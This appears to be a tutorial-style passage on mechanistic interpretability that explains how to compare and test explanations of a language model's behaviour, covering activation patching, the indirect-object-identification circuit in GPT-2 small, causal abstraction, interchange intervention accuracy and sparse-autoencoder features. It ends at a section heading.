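# Comparing and matching explanations of a model's behaviour across levels of abstraction

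## What an explanation of a model is, and when two need comparing

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers can see every number inside it and every operation it performs, but usually cannot tell why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the network's internals. An *explanation*, which papers in the field also call an interpretation or a hypothesis, is an account of how a model produces a given behaviour, at any level of detail.

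One explanation of a model's behaviour may be a sentence about inputs and outputs, while another explanation of the same behaviour lists two dozen numbered parts. They may differ because one is wrong, or only because one leaves out more than the other. An explanation's *level of abstraction* is the choice of which parts and values it mentions, and which it omits or groups together.

Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that a person and a model can do equally well on a test by quite different means, so a record of inputs and outputs is weak evidence about the mechanism in between. On their account, a mechanistic explanation names the parts, what each one does and how they together produce the behaviour. Researchers can check such an explanation by intervening, which means changing a part and seeing what happens to the output.

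### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026). A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing two kinds of *component*. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier one to set a weight for each earlier position, then copies information, called the *value*, from those with high weights. An *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, from which later components read. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector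 into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token.

The *activations* of a component are the numbers it outputs while the model processes one input. Most individual numbers, or neurons, do not stand for a single concept. Keller and Eisenmann recount an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the neurons in a GPT-2 model. The descriptions matched the neurons' behaviour well for somewhat more than 1,000 neurons and failed for the great majority, partly because many neurons respond to several concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they take to stand for one concept each.

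A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The older and more common kind consists of attention heads and MLP blocks, but some researchers build circuits out of features instead. In one such circuit for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the route from "Dallas" to the capital "Austin" runs through an intermediate feature for "Texas".

### Activation patching

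*Activation patching* is the standard way to test whether a part of a model matters. It takes two prompts and three runs, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with landmarks. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the saved one from the first run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. If the output doesn't change, the information was elsewhere. In practice, experimenters repeat this for every layer and position. Some papers call the same operation an interchange intervention, and later tests use it to compute a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

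A patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Components that register that the sentence is in English, or that it is about a location, do the same thing in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress this, and also that the direction of the patch matters. Suppose one prompt is clean (the model shows the behaviour) and the other corrupted (it does not). For component *k* and a performance measure *F*, the effect of patching clean activations into the corrupted run is

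$$\Delta F(k) = F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}} \text{ with } a_k^{\text{clean}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where *M* is the model, *x* the prompt and *a* the activation. A large value means that the activation was enough to restore the behaviour. Patching the other way, from corrupted into clean, tests whether the behaviour needs it. These can come apart. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one of them changes nothing and a test of necessity misses both. If the job takes both heads, restoring one of them changes nothing, and a test of sufficiency misses both.

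### One behaviour, explained four times

Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a capable model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task *indirect object identification* (IOI) and worked out how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and is tiny by present standards. IOI is a good case for comparing explanations because many exist; *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls it the most-replicated task in circuit discovery.

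An explanation can simply describe a model's behaviour. For example, given two names, one of them repeated, the model predicts the name that occurs once. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model. The figures probably differ because of the scoring, since beating one rival name is easier than beating every other token in the vocabulary. Even an explanation this simple therefore depends on how the behaviour is measured.

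*As an algorithm*, the explanation is that the model finds the names in the sentence, suppresses the repeated one, and copies the other. The behaviour alone would fit a different rule equally well, namely "pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause". The two rules give different results when both names occur twice, for example when a short extra sentence about Mary comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. The second rule still gives "Mary", but the first has no unrepeated name to copy. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This favours the first rule, though they say they do not fully understand what happens inside the model on these inputs.

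Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour as a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, which they traced backwards from the output. They used path patching, a variant of patching in which a patch affects only one chosen connection. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction Heads, fed by Previous Token Heads, deliver much the same information by another route. At the last token, four S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and write into the queries of three Name Mover Heads, which shifts those heads' attention away from "John" and towards "Mary". The Name Mover Heads copy whatever name they attend to.

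The remaining two classes are not part of the three-step algorithm. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads do little until the regular Name Movers are disabled, and then take over, so disabling all the regular Name Movers reduced the logit gap by only 5%.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences about three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit gap, a closeness they call *faithfulness*. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model. For some sets of heads, found by deliberate search, the two then differed by up to 87% of the original gap, so the circuit is missing something. It also leaves out the MLP blocks, although disabling all of those after the first layer destroyed the behaviour.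 *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) used a different method and again found the S-Inhibition Heads to be the strongest input to the Name Movers' queries. The circuit's reported size varies, however. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 heads in six groups, the figures one gets by dropping the eight backup heads.

*As activations.* The most detailed explanation describes what the heads write. The S-Inhibition Heads add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) recounts that the Name Movers use this signal in their queries. Wang and colleagues split the signal into two parts, the identity of the repeated name ("John") and the position where it first appeared. Both matter, but position matters more. When they altered only the position information coming out of the Duplicate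 Token and Induction Heads, the logit gap fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position produced less than 8% of that fall. "Ignore the name in that place" is therefore a more accurate description of the activations than "suppress the repeated name".

### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. In 1976, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* distinguished four levels of description, which Marr's 1982 book reduced to three. The *computational* level describes the problem a system solves, the *algorithmic* level the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level the physical parts that carry them out. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these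 levels with a cash register, which adds numbers (computation) by working through decimal digits from the right and carrying (algorithm), using mechanical or electronic parts (implementation). The paper holds that accounts at different levels should be consistent, and that an inconsistency calls for further investigation.

Machine learning researchers first used the levels to describe how a network learns, as in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020). In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) apply them to what a trained network has learned, and divide the middle level into the study of representations and the study of the operations on them. They warn that without some interpretation, the only "algorithm" one can give is the network's entire calculation, which explains nothing.

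Researchers disagree about which level of analysis circuits belong to. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, treat circuit studies as implementation, as do He and colleagues. Keller and Eisenmann place circuit analysis at the algorithmic level and keep implementation for single neurons. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) suggests why both are possible, since it assigns "how" questions to the algorithmic level and "where" questions to implementation. The IOI circuit answers both kinds, since it specifies where a certain head is (in layer 9) and how it works (it copies the name it attends to).

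Marr's levels are useful for classifying claims about a model but too coarse for deciding whether two claims agree. For example, a list of attention heads and a description of position signals can both count as implementation-level explanations, yet differ in how much detail they give. We can use formal causal models to specify more precisely what each explanation includes.

### Three comparisons, and what an auditor needs from each

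The comparison matters most to someone who has to rely on the result. An auditor is an outside party who tests a model or checks its developer's claims, and the auditor's access limits which explanations they can check. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with varying access. More queries and computing power helped more than access to internals when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Some audits can therefore rely on behaviour alone, but an auditor who sees only outputs cannot check a claim about heads or activations.

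**A simple and a detailed account of one model.** A developer might give an auditor the three-step IOI algorithm and keep the 26 heads as supporting evidence. The auditor will read the short version and needs to know that it is true of the network. Where the steps predict that a change will alter the answer, the corresponding change inside the model should alter it. The auditor also needs to know what the short version leaves out (here the backup and negative heads) and which inputs it has been tested on. A plausible summary with citations does not provide this information. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a language model write audit reports on policy passages. In one condition, the model was given evidence from inside a second model, but the evidence belonged to a different passage. Reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports in that condition as both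 largely correct and seriously misusing their evidence.

**Two accounts of one model by different analysts.** "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion," writes Mahale (2026) in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale varied the settings of circuit discovery on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Of the two most common results, one located the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. Not every such conflict is real. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about one mechanism until a third showed that both were partly right. Haklay and colleagues note that equally valid explanations may differ in framing or level of abstraction. To tell a difference in wording or detail from a contradiction, an auditor needs each analyst's prompts, metric and method as well as the conclusion.

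**Accounts of two models.** An explanation of one model may not hold for another. This matters to researchers who study a small model and apply the result to a large one because large models take more resources to interpret. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give this use of small models as a main reason for comparing models. They cite earlier work on IOI that found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, but a different one in the Pythia family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) covers three models of roughly a billion parameters and finds that the most important heads differ between them. The same question arises when a developer updates a model that has already passed an audit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that individual heads in the IOI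 circuit change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. An auditor who had approved the algorithm might therefore keep the old finding, while one who had approved a list of heads would have to check it again. Both would need evidence from the new model, because matching outputs would not reveal a change of mechanism.

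## Stating an explanation at a chosen level of detail

A three-step algorithm is hard to check against a list of 26 attention heads, because one is a procedure and the other is a list of parts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) expresses both as causal models. Once two explanations are in that form, a researcher can state exactly what the shorter one leaves out.

### Causal models

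A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a *mechanism*, a function that computes its value from the input and earlier variables. The models here are deterministic, so the input fixes the value of every variable. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its mechanism with a constant and leave the other mechanisms unchanged. A causal model therefore describes both the answers a system gives and the answers it would give if someone changed an intermediate step.

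A written algorithm fits this form easily. Geiger and colleagues use a task with four shapes in two pairs, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has three variables after the input:

$$Y_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad Y_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

An expression in square brackets is true if the statement inside holds and false otherwise. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, $Y_1$ is true and $Y_2$ is false, so the answer $Z$ is false. Forcing $Y_2$ to be true makes $Z$ true.

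A neural network can also be written in this form, with more variables. For the same task, Geiger and colleagues built a network with eight input neurons, three hidden layers of eight, and two output neurons. Each neuron is a variable whose value is a number, and its mechanism takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and sets negative results to zero. In a transformer, the output of each attention head and MLP block at each position can be treated as a variable whose value is a vector, with mechanisms given by the weights.

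An *alignment map* (unrelated to AI alignment) specifies which parts of the network correspond to each variable of the algorithm and how to translate their values. Here, four neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$, and certain patterns of numbers in each group count as "true". The remaining 16 hidden neurons correspond to no variable. The match is exact because Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand. In a trained network, they note, one cannot tell from the weights alone whether the network implements the algorithm, so one has to test it.

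The variables need not be single neurons. One can first rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates without losing information, like rotating the axes of a graph. New coordinates can separate features that grouping whole neurons cannot, since features are often directions that share the same neurons.

### Describing a part exactly or the whole roughly

There are two ways to make a network's computation small enough to understand, which the online essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* names after two operations on sets. A *subset* explanation covers part of the computation in full, while a *quotient* explanation covers all of it in less detail by treating different things as the same. The essay compares a subset to one chapter of a book and a quotient to a summary of the whole book.

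In the essay, the IOI circuit is a subset explanation because it covers a few heads in detail on a narrow set of sentences. The essay's example of a quotient is the usual account of image classifiers, in which early layers detect curves and later layers combine them into more complicated shapes and finally a label. That account applies to every image but predicts no output exactly. The two kinds of explanation converge as the subset grows and the quotient becomes more detailed. Researchers explained nearly everything that a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) does, so their account counts as either kind.

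A subset explanation (a detailed account of one part) and a quotient explanation (a rough account of the whole) can both be right and have almost nothing in common. They can conflict only where the rough account implies something about the part the detailed one covers, so they should be compared there. The essay also links subset explanations to a limited set of inputs. A commenter objects that a rough account, too, holds only within some range of inputs. This seems right, so both kinds need a statement of the inputs they cover. Many explanations mix the two kinds, such as the three-step IOI algorithm, which is a rough description of a small part.

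### Three simplifying operations

Geiger and colleagues break simplification down into three operations, which a small sum can illustrate. Suppose a system adds two digits, $A$ and $B$, as some people do in their heads. It works out how far $A$ is from ten, carries 1 if $B$ is at least that large, and finds the units digit separately:

$$D = 10 - A, \qquad C = [B \ge D], \qquad U = (A + B) \bmod 10$$

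Here a true bracket counts as 1 and a false one as 0. For 7 + 8, the operations give:

| Operation | Variables between input and output | Values for 7 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | gap to ten, carry, units digit | 3, 1, 5 |
| Marginalization | carry, units digit | 1, 5 |
| Variable merge | sum | 15 |
| Value merge | size of the sum | "10 or more" |

*Marginalization* removes a variable and connects its inputs directly to the variables that depended on it. Removing the gap $D$ changes the rule for the carry to "1 if $B$ is at least $10 - A$". The subtraction still happens, but as part of the carry's rule. Switching a component off in a circuit experiment, by contrast, removes its computation. Leaving the MLP blocks out of the IOI circuit, for instance, is acceptable as a choice of what to describe, but not as a claim that the behaviour doesn't need them.

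*Variable merge* replaces a group of variables with a single one that holds all their values. For example, the carry 1 and the units digit 5 become the pair (1, 5), which we can write as 15. The merge keeps all the information about a run, but we can no longer change the carry and let the units digit be computed as usual, because the two are now one variable.

*Value merge* treats several values of a variable as the same. For example, 15 and every other two-digit sum become "10 or more". This is legitimate only if nothing later depends on the exact sum. The merge works for a system that only reports whether the answer has two digits, but not for one that writes the answer, because 7 + 8 and 7 + 9 are both "10 or more" but have different answers. It can also work for only part of an answer. In 27 + 38, the sum 7 + 8 affects the tens digit (2 + 3 + 1 = 6) only through whether it reaches ten,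 so the merged value is enough to explain the tens digit but not the whole answer.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment map is equivalent to one marginalization, followed by one variable merge and then one value merge. A summary therefore differs from its network only in what it omits, what it groups together, and which values it treats as equal. The summary of the shapes network omits 16 neurons, groups the others, and replaces their numerical values with shapes and truth values.

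Value merges are easy to get wrong. Another of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Two hidden units compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, replacing negative results with zero, and a third computes $x_1 + x_2$. The output is half the sum of the three units. For 7 and 8, the units hold 0, 1 and 15, and the output is 8. Geiger and colleagues remove the third unit, merge the other two, and reduce the merged variable to a yes or no for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting rule outputs the first number if yes and the second if no.

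The rule matches the network on every ordinary input, but not under intervention. On the input 10 and 7, the two difference units hold 3 and 0. If those values are copied into the run on 7 and 8, the rule predicts 7, but the network outputs half of 3 + 0 + 15, which is 9, because its output depends on the size of the difference as well as its sign. Geiger and colleagues present the rule as a causal abstraction of the network, which requires interventions on matched variables to have matching effects. After the last merge, the rule does not meet that requirement.

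### Two explanations that are always true

Without any of the three operations, the explanation is the network itself, with every weight and activation. Nobody can dispute it, and Geiger and colleagues remark that in this sense researchers already know everything about how a model works at the lowest level. But it gives a person no understanding. At the other extreme, marginalizing everything between input and output leaves a single box containing whatever function the network computes. This explanation is also exactly right, but for 7 + 8 it amounts to "the answer is 15".

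An explanation at full detail and one that treats the whole network as a single box both pass any test of accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot separate a useful explanation from a useless one. Neither helps in comparing networks, because two networks with different weights never have the same explanation at full detail, and two with the same outputs always have the same single-box explanation. Sun and Toneva found that definitions of equivalence give pathological results if they ignore the level of abstraction, so they tie every interpretation to a chosen level. They also define a measure of how abstract an interpretation is, called *interpretive compression*.

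### Whether there is a smallest natural unit

Choosing a level would be easier if networks had natural smallest parts. Analysts could then state every explanation in those parts and compare the lists. Most neurons are too mixed to serve, so the main candidates have been the features learned by *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary:

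$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ a constant. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalizes having many features active at once. The researcher chooses $m$, the number of features.

The features change with $m$. In *feature splitting*, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If splitting were the only change, a small dictionary would be a coarser version of a large one, and an analyst could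 get from the large one to the small one by merging features.

Leask and colleagues found a messier relation between SAEs of different sizes when they tested whether SAE features are *canonical*, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. They used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two for Gemma 2 2B. To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve it, so the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

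To test whether features can be divided, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

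Leask and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty on active features. For objects in three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two per object. A large one might learn nine, one for each combination, because each object then needs only one active feature. Neither set is a coarser version of the other. Merging the three blue combinations gives "blue", but getting "square" as well would require putting "blue square" in two groups, which a variable merge does not allow. Two analysts could therefore describe the same computation with different sets of features without disagreeing.

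These results are evidence against treating the features of any one SAE as the smallest units. Such units may still exist, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether they do. Their study covered only two language models and no very large SAEs.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat a unit as atomic only relative to the vocabulary chosen for the explanation. Evaluators have to fix the list of concepts at a stated level of detail before asking whether features match them. An SAE with fewer features than concepts either misses some concepts or mixes several together, while an SAE with more features than concepts has duplicates or features that never fire.

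Zhang and Wang also found, across hundreds of SAEs, that the features with the largest share of the activation are harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Each SAE had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, but the ten that fired most often made up 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and more than 30% in some. An explanation written in terms of features may therefore depend most on the features with the least reliable labels.

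### Grouping features into supernodes

Even well-labelled features are usually too numerous to read one by one. Researchers often trace a behaviour with an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the features or neurons active on one prompt, and its edges are estimates of how much each contributes to the others and to the output. After pruning, the graph may still have 40 to several hundred nodes, so analysts group nodes with similar roles into *supernodes*. For example, in the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the features related to Texas form one supernode. Grouping the nodes is a variable merge, and summing up their activity under one label is a value merge.

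Doing this by hand is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a full graph takes one or two hours. Several recent papers automate the work.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do. For each neuron, it estimates how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. It then calculates how similar two neurons are on each measure, sets any negative similarity to zero, and combines the two similarities, $a$ and $b$, as $2ab/(a+b)$. The result is low if either similarity is low, which keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. On questions about state capitals in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group were direct opposites, compared with 10% to 14% for k-means, a standard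 clustering method. Switching off one group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

Arora and colleagues still chose the level of detail by hand, setting the number of groups to 64 for the full analysis. The data were only a weak guide to this choice. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, their method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so the neurons do not seem to fall into sharply separate groups at either setting.

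Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups. The prompt determines how detailed the groups are. For the Dallas question, the surrounding Southern states might share one group while Texas has a separate one. For 97 of 100 such questions put to Gemma 2 2B, the method produced a group for the middle step, the state or country. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely.

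The result also depended on the starting units. When Patel and colleagues used the model's neurons instead of learned features, the method put only 22% of the nodes into groups, compared with 60% for learned features. In the example about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the "Vermont" group disappeared, so an analyst who started from neurons would have reported no middle step.

The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier work had found that language models add along two parallel routes, one for exact single-digit sums and one for the rough size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names describing an arithmetic step. Most were labels for particular digits or the plus sign, so an explanation of 7 + 8 might list the 7, the 8 and the plus sign but omit the carry.

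Yet these groups did well on the usual checks. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model correctly picked the one feature from that group 87% of the time, against 10% by chance. Patel and colleagues point out that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it is necessary to the explanation.

Intervening on the groups is a more demanding check. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features with the same role and name into supernodes, then suppresses the supernodes for one entity and amplifies those for another. For comparison, it makes an equally large intervention on features chosen only for their influence in the graph. The grouping has added nothing if intervening on the supernodes has no more effect than intervening on these features.

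### Choosing a level for a question

*Fanoos*, by Bayani and Mitsch, describes an older system that explains learned controllers and lets the user ask for a more or less abstract answer. They argue that the right level depends on the situation and the goal as well as on who is asking. Someone buying a self-driving car may want to know what it does when it detects a person ahead, and "it brakes if it is slow enough and swerves if it is not" answers that. An engineer checking the car's motors needs the exact commands.

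A more precise rule from philosophy is that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "Because the target was crimson" is too detailed an explanation, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one. "Because it was coloured" is too coarse. By the same rule, an explanation of a network should keep the distinctions that affect the output in question and drop the rest. Researchers therefore have to decide which output to explain, and on which inputs, before they choose the variables.

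The level of detail also depends on what people plan to do to the model. An explanation of why GPT-2 small continues an ordinary IOI sentence with "Mary" can leave out the backup heads, but it has to include them if someone plans to disable the Name Mover Heads.

Two explanations should be compared at a level of detail where they can still differ. Suppose one analyst thinks GPT-2 small suppresses the repeated name, and another thinks it ignores whichever name appears in a certain position. If they merge name and position into a single variable, "information about the repeat", their explanations become identical, and the merged version can't be used to tell which analyst is right.

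For SAEs, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. This is sensible, but it lets an analyst pick the size that gives the most appealing result, so a report should list the sizes tried.

Stating the IOI explanation in full lets another analyst disagree with any one of the choices in it. The variables might be the names in the sentence, the place where the repeated name first appears, and the output. The mechanism for the output would be "copy the name that is not in that place", and the alignment map would match the place to a signal that the S-Inhibition Heads write at the last token. The explanation would cover sentences with two names, one of them repeated, and would omit the backup heads, the negative heads and the MLP blocks.

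## Testing a simple explanation against a detailed one

To test a causal model against a network, researchers change the same intermediate step in both and compare the results.

Suppose a network always adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, correctly. One explanation is that it adds $a$ and $b$ first, then adds $c$. Another is that it adds $b$ and $c$ first, then adds $a$. Both give the right answer on every input, so testing the network on more sums can't distinguish between them. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses a similar network to introduce the usual four-step method for telling such explanations apart.

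1. Write the explanation as a causal model. The explanation here becomes $S = a + b$, with output $S + c$, and the rival becomes $T = b + c$, with output $a + T$.
2. Choose an alignment map. The researcher might guess that one neuron in the network's hidden layer holds $S$.
3. Run interchange interventions, which are activation patches from a *source* input into a run on a *base* input. In the causal model, the researcher copies the value of $S$ from source to base in the same way.
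4. Compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of these swaps after which the network's output is what the causal model predicts.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. The ordinary answers are 6 and 16. After the swap, each explanation predicts something else:

| Added first | Value copied from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
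| $b$ and $c$ | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 4 + 7 = 11 | 2 + 11 = 13 |

An output of 12 would be evidence that the network adds $a$ and $b$ first. An output of 13 would be evidence against this, but would fit two other explanations equally well. With the source (4, 6, 9), the three explanations predict different outputs, namely 13, 16 and 15.

Other outputs suggest that the alignment map is wrong. If the answer stays at 6, the neuron probably plays no part in the sum. If it becomes 16, the neuron already holds the total. A failed swap could therefore mean that the explanation or the map is wrong, so the researcher has to try other locations before rejecting the explanation.

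If 92 of 100 swaps come out as predicted, IIA is 0.92. If the swaps were chosen at random, the true figure is plausibly between about 0.85 and 0.96. Some of the successes are uninformative, because both orders of addition predict the same output when $a$ and $c$ differ by the same amount between base and source. With random digits from 0 to 9, this happens in about 7% of swaps, so the wrong explanation would score about 0.07 even on a network that follows the other explanation perfectly. If all eight failures have $a + b$ above 9, the explanation may hold only for sums without a carry.

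### What causal abstraction requires

The theory behind this test predates its use on neural networks. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces it to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, which starts from experiments suggesting that higher total cholesterol could both raise and lower the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL cholesterol, which affect the heart differently. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no single effect, because the effect depends on how much of each type is used. As a result, a model with total cholesterol as a variable cannot be consistent with a more detailed model that has both types.

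Rubenstein and colleagues called the consistency they wanted an *exact transformation*. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, let $\mathcal{L}$ be the detailed model and $\mathcal{H}$ the simple one. A function $\tau$ translates the values of all the variables in $\mathcal{L}$ into values for $\mathcal{H}$, and a function $\omega$ translates interventions. $\mathcal{H}$ is an exact transformation of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

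$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the detailed model after the intervention, and Solve gives the resulting values of all its variables. We get the left side by intervening on the network, running it, and translating the result, and the right side by translating the intervention and running the explanation with it. The two sides must agree on every variable. In the example, both should give $S = 9$ and an output of 12.

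Beckers and Halpern (2019) added stricter conditions. The one that matters most here, *constructive abstraction*, requires the kind of alignment map that the three simplifying operations produce. In this map, the low-level variables are divided into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and each group has its own function for translating its values.

Researchers rarely write the translation of values by hand. Geiger and colleagues derive it by running both models on the same inputs, so the neuron's activation on (4, 5, 7) counts as "$S = 9$". This gives a meaning only to activations that some input produces, which is why the interventions copy activations from real runs instead of inserting arbitrary numbers. If two inputs give the neuron the same activation but have different values of $S$, the translation assigns two values to one activation, and the explanation is false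 under that translation.

For a very small task, researchers can check every case. The shapes task has 81 inputs, because each of four positions holds one of three shapes. That makes 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations when the two intermediate variables take their values from different sources. Geiger and colleagues verified that their hand-built network passes. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers test a sample.

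### Scoring an approximate match

One failed intervention is enough to break an exact abstraction, so researchers usually want to know how close the match is. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern defined approximate abstraction for this purpose, using a distance between the results of the two models. Geiger and colleagues generalize the idea to a score that depends on three choices:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

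Sim measures how similar the two results are, $P$ gives the probability of running each intervention, and $\mathbb{S}$ turns the individual similarities into one number, for example by averaging them. IIA is the version in which Sim is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if they are not, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the average:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\big[\,1 \text{ if } \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),\ \text{else } 0\,\big]$$

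The verdict on an explanation can depend on how its errors are combined and which inputs are tested. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern used the largest distance over all interventions instead of an average. By that standard, an explanation with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.92 is still judged by its worst failure. Geiger and colleagues note that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs and much less on others. An auditor should therefore ask for the IIA on the inputs that matter most, as well as the overall figure.

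The choice of $P$ also determines how much the test adds to ordinary testing. If the base and source are always the same input, every swap leaves the network unchanged and IIA equals the network's accuracy. When the inputs differ, IIA may not equal accuracy. Stanford AI Lab reports that models can have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect IIA, which means that they solve it in a different way from the one the explanation describes.

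Geiger and colleagues also describe the usual test of a circuit as a comparison with a high-level model that has only an input, an output, and a switch that disables everything outside the circuit. The IOI circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit gap in this kind of test, which showed that the circuit's heads are nearly enough to produce the behaviour. The test did not check the algorithm that the heads are supposed to follow, because the switch is the only intermediate variable. Testing the algorithm requires intervening on its own variables, such as the position of the repeated name.

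### Learning where a variable is stored

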